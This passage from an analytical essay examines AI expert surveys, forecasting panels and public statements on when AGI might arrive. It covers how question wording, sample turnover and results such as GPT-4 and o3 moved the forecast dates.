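A fair objection to pooling is that 2073 averages contradictory answers and describes nobody's opinion. Adamczewski replies that the 2047 date already does this by merging the years and probabilities framings, and that readers will remember one number whatever the researchers do. Some evidence supports the second point. Of the first 20 articles that a search found citing the 2023 survey, seven gave a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six of them gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both. Anyone who knows the survey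 only from citations is therefore likely to have seen the 2047 date for HLMI but not the 2116 date for FAOL.

### Forecasting what colleagues will say

LEAP had a different problem with wording. Its first wave, in 2025, described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms every freelance software engineer and writes novels fit for a Pulitzer Prize. Respondents estimated what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. The Forecasting Research Institute initially reported the average answers as a 23% chance of rapid progress and a 28% chance of slow progress.

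Bouchard objected that a forecast share of votes is not a probability. An election forecaster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that the candidate will win. Similarly, a panelist who expects 30% of colleagues to pick the slow scenario would write 30% whether nearly certain or quite unsure of that share.

An example shows how far apart the two quantities can be. Suppose Ruth gives rapid progress a 20% chance. If it happens, she expects 90% of the panel to say so, and if it doesn't, she expects 10% to say so anyway. The share she should expect on average is

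$$0.2 \times 90\% + 0.8 \times 10\% = 26\%$$

If she gives the single most likely share instead, she answers 10%. If she misreads the question as asking for her own probability, she answers 20%. Piet is sure that progress will be moderate but thinks about a quarter of his colleagues are easily impressed, so he also answers 26%. A reader couldn't work out either person's view of AI from that number.

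Connacher Murphy, one of the report's authors, defended the design. He argued that nobody can objectively settle in 2030 which scenario came true, but votes can be counted, so the institute can score the forecasts and reward accuracy. That is a good reason to ask about votes, but the answers are still predicted vote shares rather than probabilities that each scenario will happen. By early December 2025 the institute had reworded its report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

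Other surveys have kept the future panel but asked directly for a probability. The Forecasting Research Institute did so in its 2026 question on AGI. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, reused the three scenarios and asked for the probability that each would be the panel's most common choice. But they also told respondents how the average LEAP expert had answered, which may have pulled the new answers towards the old ones.

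Bouchard's original complaint was that the scenarios had no option for less progress than the slow one, in which AI does about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours and household robots make coffee. Calling this much progress "slow" might lead respondents to treat it as the least that could happen. Murphy answered that the question asked only for the best match, so a world with less progress would still count as slow, and that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already come true. Bouchard had called the slow scenario close to AGI, which looks wrong for the software part at least, because by May 2026 METR had measured a model that completed three-hour software tasks 80% of the time.

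Bouchard has the better argument about bias, though, because asking a question in only one way cannot show how much its wording matters. If ESPAI had asked only about HLMI, no one could have told from the answers that a question about occupations would produce a date 69 years later. Murphy said that LEAP includes experiments on framing, and those could settle the point, whereas rereading the scenarios can't.

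### No settled view, or a badly measured one

Most respondents may have no settled date in mind, which would be consistent with these results. Or they may have one that short questions with ambiguous words measure badly.

Some respondents misunderstood the questions. In 2023, Grace and colleagues discarded answers from 206 people whose probabilities fell as the years went on, which is impossible because a milestone reached by 2033 has also been reached by 2043. Some of these people gave three probabilities that added up to 100%, as if they were dividing 100% among the dates. Less obvious misreadings would have stayed in the data. In the FAOL answers for 2080 and 2100, AI Impacts found one large cluster of respondents near 0% and another near 100%. These might be people who took "all occupations" strictly and people who took it loosely, but they could equally be two groups that understood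 the question and disagree about AI.

However, ambiguous words cannot explain the difference between the framings, because "Within how many years is there a 50% chance?" and "what is the chance within 20 years?" are about the same event, with the same definition. If respondents had a settled probability curve over dates, hundreds of them would have to misread it in the same direction. A simpler explanation is that most of them had no curve until they answered. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought extensively about when AI would become smarter than people.

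A researcher can have a firm theory of intelligence without having a date for AGI. Someone might be convinced that AGI needs two inventions that nobody has made yet, but have no idea whether they will take 10 years or 60. That person's date would change with the wording of the question, without any change in the theory. ESPAI's wording experiments can't detect this because they compare dates, not reasons. They also can't show that any individual is inconsistent, because each version of the question went to a different group. Asking the same people both versions, showing them any conflict and letting them revise their answers would reveal who had reasons for preferring one date to another.

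The wording effects are good evidence that most respondents lack a settled forecast, but only moderate evidence that they lack a theory. One result hints that they may extrapolate from recent progress. Grace and colleagues asked respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they began working in it. Someone who has seen a third of the distance covered in 10 years would expect, at the same pace, to wait 20 more. The median projection from these answers was 19 years, fairly close to the survey's 24 years for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and far from its 93 for full automation of labor (FAOL). People who date HLMI may be making a similar calculation, which the questions about surgeons and truck drivers may interrupt. The match could also be a coincidence, since human-level performance in one area is a much lower bar than HLMI.

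Wording can therefore shift the date by 17 years or by 69, a difference as large as the gaps between many of the groups that earlier surveys compared. Comparisons are safest between answers to identically worded questions, and ESPAI has kept its main questions almost unchanged since 2016.

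## How forecasts move after new results

ESPAI's wording has barely changed since 2016, so it can't explain a change in the dates between rounds. New respondents could explain one, and so could new results in AI. These are the dates by which respondents collectively gave each milestone a 50% chance:

| Asked in | HLMI | Years remaining | FAOL | Years remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 | 2136 | 120 |
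| 2022 | 2060 | 38 | 2164 | 142 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 | 93 |

From 2016 to 2022, the forecast HLMI date moved only one year earlier, as would be expected if respondents had a stable theory. The wait got shorter almost entirely because six years had passed. Using a preliminary date of 2059, AI Impacts reported in *2022 AI expert survey results* that the timeline had become about eight years shorter, but six of those years were due to the passage of time.

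During those six years, Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI released GPT-3, which could write fluent prose, in 2020. If every impressive result led researchers to expect HLMI sooner, the forecast date should have moved earlier. Perhaps researchers in 2016 already expected about this much progress and so had no reason to revise their forecasts. Or progress may have been faster than they expected, but this only offset the effect of six years passing without HLMI, which on its own pushes the median forecast later.

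The FAOL forecast is harder to explain, because it moved 28 years later over the same period. It is hard to think of anything between 2016 and 2022 that should have delayed the automation of every occupation that much without also delaying the automation of every task. Some of the shift is probably noise from people misreading the question. Even *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes FAOL as requiring economic deployment, which the question tells respondents to ignore.

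Dates for narrower tasks mostly moved later too. Of the 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues could compare with the 2016 answers, 15 had later dates in the newer surveys. Part of this shift must come from the time that passed between surveys. But the researchers kept tasks on the list even if they thought AI had already done them, so some respondents may have given future dates for things that had already happened.

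### Thirteen years in fourteen months

The 2022 survey closed in August of that year and the next one opened in October 2023, after what AI Impacts called "an eventful fourteen months". OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 the following March. Between the two surveys, the HLMI date moved 13 years earlier and the FAOL date 48 years earlier.

The change between the 2022 and 2023 surveys is unlikely to be due to chance. Grace and colleagues tested it among respondents who had supplied years, and found p-values of 0.0001 for HLMI and 0.0052 for FAOL. If opinion had not changed, differences at least this large would appear in about one survey in 10,000 for HLMI and one in 200 for FAOL. The change in HLMI is also visible despite the effect of question wording. Asking for probabilities produces later dates, but the half of respondents asked that way in 2023 still put HLMI less than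 37 years away, the combined forecast from 2022.

The jump looks smaller as a change in probability. In 2022 the average respondent gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2060. The 2023 curve reaches 50% in 2047 and, by AI Impacts' later reanalysis, 80% in 2110. A straight line between those points gives 56% by 2060, and the true figure is probably a little higher because such curves tend to flatten as they rise. So a gain of perhaps ten percentage points moved the 50% date by 13 years. The 10% date, where the curve is steeper, moved only from 2029 to 2027.

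Measured from 2023, the forecast waits for HLMI and FAOL each shrank by about a third between the 2022 and 2023 answers. The wait fell from six years to four for the 10% date for HLMI, from 37 years to 24 for the 50% date for HLMI, and from 141 years to 93 for the 50% date for FAOL. This is roughly what would happen if researchers had kept their estimate of how far AI had to go but decided that it was progressing one and a half times as fast.

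Forecasts for narrow tasks don't fit this as well. Cutting a six-year wait by a third would bring a task two years closer, but forecasts for the 32 tasks in both surveys moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later. Researchers seem to have changed their minds more about AI in general than about specific tasks such as folding laundry or writing a hit song. If they had based their HLMI forecasts on the difficulty of individual tasks, I'd expect the task forecasts to have moved at least as much in proportion.

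### Did the sample change?

The publication venues added in 2023 can't explain the jump, because authors there held similar opinions to authors at the original two conferences.

A change in where respondents had studied could not explain the 13-year shift either. Forecasts from those who had studied in Asia and those who had not differed by 11 years, so the date would have moved by only about 11 years even if nobody in the 2022 sample had studied in Asia and everybody in the 2023 sample had. The actual change in the mix was much smaller.

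Turnover within each conference is harder to rule out. AI Impacts assumes that some people remember taking the survey before, but most respondents in 2023 were new to it, since there were nearly four times as many as in 2022. If optimists join a field and sceptics stop publishing, the average forecast can move earlier without anyone changing their mind. But fourteen months is a short time for turnover to move the average by 13 years, so most of the jump probably comes from researchers who came to expect HLMI sooner.

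### Beliefs that stayed put

Some of the survey's questions are more theoretical. One presents the argument that if AI does nearly all research and development, a feedback loop could cause an "intelligence explosion", making technology advance more than ten times faster within five years. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, the median respondent gave this argument about an even chance of being broadly right. The median chance that AI would be vastly better than people at every profession within two years of HLMI was 10% in all three surveys. The median chance that this would happen within 30 years of HLMI rose from 50% in 2016 to 60% in 2022, and was still 60% in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

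Researchers changed their forecast for the arrival of HLMI by 13 years but hardly changed their view of what would follow it. This is only weak evidence that they revise their dates in response to news but not their more theoretical beliefs, because people tend to answer such questions with round numbers, and the median of many round numbers can hide small changes. A view about what happens after HLMI also differs from a view about what it takes to get there.

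Another set of survey answers is evidence against a simple link between progress and forecast dates. Grace and colleagues asked researchers whether progress in their own area had been faster in the first or the second half of their time working in it. In 2016, 67% said the second half. That fell to 56% in 2022 and rose only to 60% in 2023. Researchers were thus most likely to report acceleration in 2016, the year when their forecasts for HLMI were furthest away. One more year barely changes how a 20-year career divides, so the 2023 answers could easily fail to reflect the effect of GPT-4, but the 2022 answers should have reflected progress since 2016.

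### Asking the same people again

Asking the same people twice removes the problem of turnover. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, did this in 2019 by writing again to all 352 people who had answered the 2016 survey. They received 84 replies and could match 49 usable ones to the earlier answers. These 49 people saw the same definition of HLMI in the same format as before. In a little over three years, their combined 50% date had moved from 2062 to 2076, lengthening the wait from 46 years to 57.

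With so few people, the difference is not statistically significant, so it doesn't show that researchers had become more pessimistic. But the result makes it unlikely that the first years of the transformer had made their forecasts much earlier.

The larger, fresh sample that Zhang and colleagues questioned in the same survey gave a date of 2060, close to the 2058 that the researchers got when they combined the 2016 answers by the same method. But the 2019 definition was easier to satisfy. It required machines to beat the median paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks, whereas the 2016 definition covered every task. Since the 2019 respondents gave nearly the same date for an easier milestone, they may have been slightly less optimistic than the 2016 group, if they noticed the difference at all.

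Forecast dates for some individual skills moved much earlier. In 2016, researchers gave AI a 50% chance of writing a *New York Times* bestseller by 2059, and in 2019 they gave it the same chance by 2034. Zhang and colleagues suggest that progress in language models may be the reason. If so, that progress led researchers in 2019 to change their forecasts for writing but not for HLMI. In 2023, however, they moved their HLMI forecasts much more than their forecasts for the typical task.

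Zhang and colleagues also reviewed 19 surveys, the first from 1972. Most put human-level AI between 2035 and 2050, but most of those since 2016 put it between 2040 and 2070. The typical published forecast therefore got later as deep learning took over the field. Some of this shift must come from who was asked, because the older polls relied more on people with a special interest in AGI and the newer ones on authors at machine-learning conferences.

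In LEAP, a larger group has answered the same question twice. Panelists forecast how important AI will be by 2040 on Nate Silver's ten-level scale of technological impact, not when AGI will arrive. They divide 100% probability across the levels, and the Forecasting Research Institute calculates each person's expected level.

| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
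| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The experts' forecasts rose by an average of 0.20 levels in nine months. This is a noticeable revision, equivalent to moving 20 percentage points of probability from level 7 (a technology of the decade, such as credit cards) to level 8 (a technology of the century, such as electricity). The superforecasters started lower and moved about twice as far, which closed half of the gap between them and the experts.

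Individual forecasts moved considerably in both directions, which the averages don't show. Of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 74% stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, 15% rose by more than a level and 11% fell by more than a level. They had all lived through the same nine months of AI news, but some may have read it differently, and others may have forgotten their first answer and made up a new one. The institute could measure how much forecasts move without any news by asking the same people twice in one week.

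Respondents also had little time to consider one of the bigger results of the spring. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR published its three-hour result on software tasks for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The record when the survey opened was an hour and a half.

### Before and after o3

The closest thing to an experiment on how a single result affects forecasts is a survey that happened to be open when OpenAI announced o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes the survey, in which volunteers predicted how AI would score on several tests by the end of 2025. It was open from November 30, 2024 to January 20, 2025, and the announcement came about three weeks in. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, 138 people forecast before the announcement and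 275 after it.

The largest change was in forecasts for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The best score before o3 was 2%, and o3 scored about 24%. Epoch AI reports that the median forecast before o3 was around 30% below the eventual score of 40.7%, and the median afterwards was around 10% above it. These must be percentage points, which puts the two medians at roughly 11% and 51%. If the 30% were relative, the earlier median would have been about 28%, but Binksmith and colleagues note that o3's 24% had already passed it.

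| | Best score so far | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before o3 | 2% | about 11% | 9 points |
| After o3 | 24% | about 51% | 27 points |

The best score rose by 22 points and the median forecast by about 40. Forecasters seem to have added the new result to their forecasts and also tripled the progress they expected in the coming year.

Whether they really expected faster progress depends on the scale, however. Scores on a test usually climb slowly at first, quickly through the middle and slowly again near the top, so a gain of nine points from 2% can be as impressive as a much larger gain from 24%. One common way to allow for this is to compare odds, the chance of solving a problem divided by the chance of failing:

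$$\text{before: } \frac{0.11/0.89}{0.02/0.98} \approx 6 \qquad\qquad \text{after: } \frac{0.51/0.49}{0.24/0.76} \approx 3.3$$

People who answered before o3 expected the odds to rise about sixfold in 2025, while those who answered after it expected them to rise a little more than threefold. Measured in odds, the later group had allowed for the jump and expected slower progress from there. Someone who firmly believes that test scores follow an S-shaped curve could have made both forecasts without changing that belief.

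Epoch AI's reviewer thinks forecasters commonly over-reacted slightly to o3, and admits to the same mistake, having expected in May 2025 that the score would clearly exceed 50%. But part of the overshoot came from the forecasters' starting figure of 24%, which was from OpenAI's own testing. In Epoch AI's tests, which decided the final result, o3 never scored above 18.7%. Adding 27 points to that would have given a forecast of 46%, halving the error.

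The comparison has some weaknesses. Nobody assigned people at random to answer early or late, and those who heard about the survey in January may have differed from its first readers. The organizers also updated the reference scores in the questionnaire partway through, so many later respondents saw higher numbers beside the question. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, Epoch AI noticed that some people with lower forecasts seemed to be reasoning from the old reference score of 55%, although o3 had reportedly reached 72%. Forecasts clearly depend a lot on what people believe the current record is, whether they learned it from the news or from the questionnaire.

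Binksmith and colleagues compared forecasts for 2025 made before and after o3, but did not do the same for HLMI dates. A surprisingly high score should lead someone to forecast an earlier date for AGI only if they think the test measures progress towards it. Epoch AI points out that whether tests measure such progress is a large part of the disagreement between Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize who has argued that AGI is several decades away. If test scores were never Erdil's reason for thinking AGI was distant, he would have no reason to revise his forecast even if o3 doubled every score in the survey.

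### The reasons forecasters give

LEAP's panelists do not seem to base their dates on what AI companies predict. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* notes that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts are for much slower progress than company leaders' warnings of imminent superintelligence imply. Panelists may still give those warnings some weight, but few have adopted the companies' dates.

A few dozen people explained their forecasts in the 2025 survey. Many forecast the revenue of three AI companies by extending the past trend, in which revenue had doubled or tripled each year. On RE-Bench, a set of open-ended problems in machine-learning research, people with middling forecasts tended to rely on past rates of improvement, though they got different answers from what should have been the same record. People with higher forecasts thought that the test's quick feedback would suit the new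 reasoning models and that companies would train for tasks of this kind.

Forecasters came closest to offering a theory when they disagreed about OSWorld, which tests whether an AI can carry out simple jobs on a computer. Those who expected slow progress argued that the jobs required skill with images, which language models tend to lack. Others expected fast progress because they saw an engineering problem that time and money would solve. Epoch AI considers the argument about images overstated, because a model can do much of the test without looking at the screen. Still, that argument is about what the task requires, so a forecaster could hold it through any number of new releases until one of them proved it wrong.

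All of these explanations concern forecasts one year ahead. Forecasters can predict next year's test scores without a theory of intelligence, and the same people might reason quite differently about 2047.

### Forecasts that can change any day

ESPAI runs about once a year at most, while users of a forecasting site can revise their forecasts at any time. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, expert forecasts in general have shifted over five years from the middle of the century towards the near term, and prediction markets now center on the 2030s. In February 2026, for example, Metaculus forecasts averaged a 50% chance of AGI by 2033. The Metaculus question requires some robotics, so it covers more than better chatbots.

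Turnover is a worse problem for a site like Metaculus than for ESPAI. Anyone can join, and people are most likely to join a forecast about AGI when AGI is in the news. If a new model attracts a thousand enthusiasts, the average forecast moves earlier even if no existing user changes their own.

Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reports that some experts now give much earlier dates than these, saying that superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027. The article's explanation is that AI is speeding up research, which could create a runaway loop. The speed-up is a recent observation, but the loop is a theory, based on the same intelligence-explosion argument on which ESPAI's respondents have been evenly split since 2016.

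### Timing and cause

Forecasts that change after a new result may have changed for other reasons. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out in the months before the 2023 survey, but Grace and colleagues also list two widely publicized open letters about AI safety and a surge in government interest. Someone who moved their HLMI forecast from 2060 to 2047 might have done so after watching GPT-4 solve a problem from their own research, or might equally have felt less foolish about naming an early date after respected colleagues signed a letter.

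The o3 comparison is better evidence because the window was only seven weeks long and the biggest reported change in forecasts was on the mathematics test, where o3 had improved most. A general change of mood would not obviously affect mathematics forecasts most. Researchers could get stronger evidence by showing a new result to a random half of a panel before it is widely known and asking the whole panel for a date the same day. Any difference between the halves would then come from the result.

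Even that experiment would not show why the result changed people's forecasts. Suppose Piet has always believed that AGI will arrive when AI can manage month-long projects, and he moves his date from 2040 to 2036 because the length of task AI can manage is growing faster than he thought. Ruth makes the same change because a demonstration impressed her. Only Piet's change follows from a theory of when AGI will arrive. To find out which of them a typical forecaster resembles, someone would have to ask forecasters in advance what result would change their forecasts, and by how much, and later check whether they changed them as they had said.

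## Dates given by prominent researchers and company leaders

Survey respondents are anonymous, so nobody can look up what one of them predicted five years earlier. People who give dates in public leave a record, and they often explain why they have changed their minds. But they choose when to speak and what counts as AGI, and some run companies that sell AI.

### The early predictions

Researchers began giving dates within a few years of the field's founding in 1956. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an anonymous website, quotes these five about general ability:

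| Speaker | Said in | What would exist | By | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herbert Simon | 1965 | Machines able to do "any work a man can do" | 1985 | 20 |
| I. J. Good | 1965 | An "ultraintelligent machine" ("more probable than not") | 2000 | 35 |
| Marvin Minsky | 1967 | A substantial solution to the problem of creating AI | About 1997 | "A generation" |
| Marvin Minsky | 1970 | A machine with an average person's general intelligence | 1973–1978 | 3–8 |
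| Hans Moravec | 1988 | Computers with humanlike abilities | About 2010 | 22 |

Simon, who later won a Nobel Prize in economics, could reason from programs he and Allen Newell had written in the 1950s, which proved theorems in logic and solved puzzles using methods modelled on how people think. Good, a mathematician who had broken codes at Bletchley Park, expected his machine to contain very large artificial neural networks. His prediction about the method was more accurate than his date. Moravec, who built robots, based his forecast on the exponential growth of computing power.

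Simon and Newell had also predicted in 1958 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. In 1968 the best programs still played well below master level, and no computer beat the champion in a match until 1997, 39 years after the prediction. If Simon's 1965 prediction is wrong by the same factor, machines will be able to do any work a man can do in 2043. That is close to the 2047 estimate from Grace and colleagues, but one chess match is no basis for a forecast.

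The 1970 quotation from Minsky may not be genuine. *Life* magazine printed it in an article about an early robot called Shakey, and Minsky later said the journalist had misquoted him. His 1967 statement gives some reason to believe him. If both quotations are accurate, he moved his predicted date about twenty years earlier between 1967 and 1970, and nothing that happened in AI in those years would justify that.

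Good did make this prediction, but the Archive lists it as falsified, which is too harsh. "More probable than not" could mean 55%, which leaves a 45% chance that the century would end without the machine.

The Archive collects only predictions that have failed or are still open, so it can't show how often early researchers were wrong. It would leave out someone who said in 1965 that human-level AI would take at least fifty years, and Michie's poll in the early 1970s found many people who expected it to take that long.

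In 2006 Dartmouth College held a conference for the fiftieth anniversary of the workshop that founded the field, and the organizers asked the audience when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Müller and Bostrom report that of the 123 people who answered, 50 said it would take more than 50 years, another 50 said it would never happen, and only nine, or about 7%, expected it within 25 years. The best-known dates from that period, Kurzweil's 2029 and Legg's 2028, were both less than 25 years away, so they matched the view of a small minority of that audience. However, "every aspect" is a demanding standard, and Kurzweil and Legg may have had an easier one in mind.

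### Always twenty years away, or just within a lifetime

The organization now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI, gathered 257 published statements about the future of AI. Armstrong and Sotala analysed the 95 that gave a usable date for human-level AI. Simon's and Moravec's dates, 20 and 22 years ahead, fall within the most common range. Müller and Bostrom write that predictions cluster around 25 years ahead "no matter at what point in time one asks", but the regrouped data show only loose clustering.

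According to the "Maes–Garreau law", people predict that technologies they long for, such as AI, will arrive just before they die. Armstrong and Sotala rejected this for AI after comparing each predicted date with the predictor's life expectancy. The early predictions don't fit the pattern either. Simon would have been 69 at his predicted date, Minsky 51 at the later end of his 1970 range, and Moravec about 62. Only Good, who would have been 84, chose a date near the end of a normal lifespan, and he outlived it by nine years.

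The law does little to explain current forecasts, because almost everyone who gives a date two or three years ahead expects to be alive then.

### The range in late 2026

Four of the statements in the next table come from company leaders. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg co-founded DeepMind, now part of Google, while Dario Amodei runs Anthropic and Sam Altman runs OpenAI. Kanchwala reports the forecasts of Hassabis and Amodei in *'It's Soon'*, and Sanders (2026) covers Altman in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*. Legg's figure comes from Digg's *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). Legg defines "Minimal AGI" as an AI that can do the kinds of thinking that people typically can.

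Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who recently joined OpenAI's board but says he speaks for himself, gave his estimate in the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026). Patel defends his own date in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), and Erdil's date comes from Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). Croxton reports the forecasting group Sentinel's date. Several people at MIRI give their view in *The Problem*, by Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025).

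| Speaker | When | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | January 2025 | AI better than almost all people at almost all tasks | Within 2–3 years |
| MIRI | August 2025 | AI more capable than any human | Possible in 1–2 years, "moderately surprised" if still 20 away |
| Hassabis | October 2026 | AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | Within 2–3 years |
| Christiano | November 2026 | Superintelligence | About a 1/3 chance within a year, if nobody slows down |
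| Sentinel | November 2026 | Superhuman AI | About 2028 (previously 2031) |
| Patel | November 2026 | Superintelligence | By 2030 |
| Legg | November 2026 | Minimal AGI | 65% before 2028 |
| Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | 50% by 2040 |
| Altman | December 2026 | The "singularity" | "On the eve", no date |

Some of these people disagree less than it seems. Legg's 65% and Christiano's one in three cover almost the same period, and one person could hold both views. Any superintelligence would also count as Minimal AGI, so

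$$P(\text{superintelligence}) = P(\text{Minimal AGI}) \times P(\text{superintelligence} \mid \text{Minimal AGI})$$

and $0.65 \times 0.51$ is about a third. That person would only have to think that if Minimal AGI arrives by the end of 2027, there is roughly an even chance of superintelligence by then too.

Christiano's estimate also doesn't tell us his median. If superintelligence had a one-in-three chance of arriving in every year that began without it, his curve would reach 50% when

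$$1 - \left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^t = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

which happens after 1.7 years, in the summer of 2028. But he might think the coming year is unusually risky because AI is starting to take over AI research. If that takeover stalled, he might then expect a long wait, and his median could be 2035 or later.

Everyone in the table who gives a median or a single date puts it at 2040 or earlier, whereas the dates from the surveys of AI authors and the LEAP panel were 2047 and 2050. Even Erdil, who names the latest date, gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. The table is a poor guide to the range of opinion among researchers, because someone who thinks AGI is sixty years away has little reason to announce it, and journalists have little reason to report it.

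### How speakers have changed their dates

Hassabis long said that AGI was at least five to ten years away, according to 程 (2026), in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*. In April 2026 he saw a very good chance of AGI within five years and called computing power the biggest bottleneck. In June he said it would take three to five years, with an error of no more than a year, and in October he said two to three years. These later statements come from 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026). Kanchwala cautions that news outlets disagree about what Hassabis said earlier in the year.

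Between June and October, the middle of his range moved about 14 months earlier, from mid-2030 to spring 2029. Including the four months that passed, the wait became 18 months shorter.

His reasons are less clear. 澎湃新闻 names Isomorphic Labs, the drug-design company he leads, as one basis for the October forecast. In February, the company reported that its system was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3, an earlier DeepMind model, in the hardest cases of predicting how drugs bind to proteins. It raised $2.1 billion from investors in May. Hassabis knew about both when he said three to five years in June, so neither explains why he said two to three in October. A system for predicting how molecules bind is also a strange reason to expect a machine with every human cognitive ability.

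Hassabis has a fairly definite idea of what AGI requires. He thinks current models lack consistent reasoning and original ideas, InternetUA's *«Це вже скоро»* (2026) reports, and in February he proposed an "Einstein test" for originality. Kanchwala describes the test as training an AI on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity. 程 describes a version that stops at 1901 and asks for Einstein's 1905 papers. Both versions are demanding, and Hassabis seems to have kept the standard while moving his date. This suggests that a forecaster can let recent progress decide when AGI will arrive without changing their view of what intelligence requires.

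Legg has probably seen the same unreleased models as Hassabis, but his date has hardly moved in 25 years. In 2001 he gave even odds of human-level AI by 2028, and he now gives a 65% chance of Minimal AGI before 2028. This consistency would be expected if he has relied on the same theory throughout, though he could still be wrong. Many people made forecasts in 2001, so at least one of their dates would probably still look reasonable by chance.

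Altman's statements are harder to convert into a date. In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman (2025) wrote that "the takeoff has started". In July 2026 he said that the singularity had arrived, according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). In December he said that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity". These statements, made within about eighteen months, are inconsistent about whether the singularity has already happened. Sanders points out that the singularity has no agreed measurable threshold, so nothing could prove any of them wrong. The 2025 essay does contain testable predictions, such as AI systems with "novel insights" in 2026 and robots doing real-world tasks in 2027.

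Patel has changed his date and now expects superintelligence by 2030 through recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI. He had argued for a year and a half that models lack basic learning abilities and that this limits how useful they are at work. He still thinks current models lack these abilities, but he has changed his mind about how fast AI could acquire them. In November 2026 he still thought it "totally wrong" to suppose that a model like GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work.

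### Interests and inside knowledge

Company leaders often talk about AGI when they are promoting a product. In September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended a press briefing for the company's new model, GPT-6 Astra, by saying "Welcome to the AGI era". He had called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and said only that it was "not unreasonable to feel" that the AGI era had begun. The headline of Constantin (2026), *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, is much firmer than his remarks. Australian specialists disputed the claim that the AGI era had begun in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, concludes that AGI has become a marketing term.

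The claim also had fewer consequences for OpenAI than it once would have. Reaching AGI had contractual effects under an earlier agreement with Microsoft, but Brockman said that the term no longer triggered anything.

Commercial interest explains some of what these people say but probably not all of it. In the interview where he said we were on the eve of the singularity, Altman also said that governments would need to limit how fast and how far automated AI research may go, which would restrict his own company. A cynic could reply that strict rules would also hold back OpenAI's smaller competitors. Christiano wants AI companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect those algorithms from theft. People who campaign against a danger, as MIRI does, also have a reason to say that it is close.

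80,000 Hours thinks company leaders are too optimistic, partly because optimists are more likely to found AI companies. It still gives their forecasts some weight, because they know the most about models the public hasn't seen. Based on their recent record, Todd suggests reading "in six months" as "in six to 18 months". The record looks worse in AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). This small website had settled five predictions by September 2026 and judged four wrong, including Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. But the site picks the "loudest" predictions, and people who make loud predictions may be less careful than their colleagues.

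### One report, many new dates

In November 2026 many people changed their forecasts after METR published a report on the pace of AI development inside Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of these changes but complains that many should have come months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how fast their work was going. That seems a little unfair, because anyone who had discounted the companies' statements as self-interested had good reason to wait for an outside organization to investigate.

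METR's report partly underlies both Christiano's and Häggström's views, so treating the three as separate evidence counts part of the report three times. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Christiano cited METR's finding as a reason for his new view, along with hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month. The day after Patel published the interview, the mathematician Olle Häggström wrote that recent events had already begun to shorten his own timeline and that the interview had added "further fuel". He gave Christiano's standing in the field as a reason to take the argument seriously (*Timelines are getting crazy short*, Häggström, 2026).

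Statisticians have a standard way to allow for this. If $n$ forecasters are equally reliable, and the errors of any two of them have a correlation of $\rho$, their average is as reliable as that of

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent forecasters. For nine speakers and a correlation of 0.5, this gives 1.8. The 0.5 is a guess, but people who revise their dates within a day of hearing each other's interviews are unlikely to be making independent mistakes.

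## Attempts to derive a date from theory

Moravec estimated the brain's computing power by comparing the retina with computer programs that did a similar job and scaling the result up to the size of the brain. He got about ten trillion operations per second, then worked out that falling hardware prices would let researchers afford that much computing by 2010. His date for humanlike computers therefore did not depend on what the AI programs of 1988 could do.

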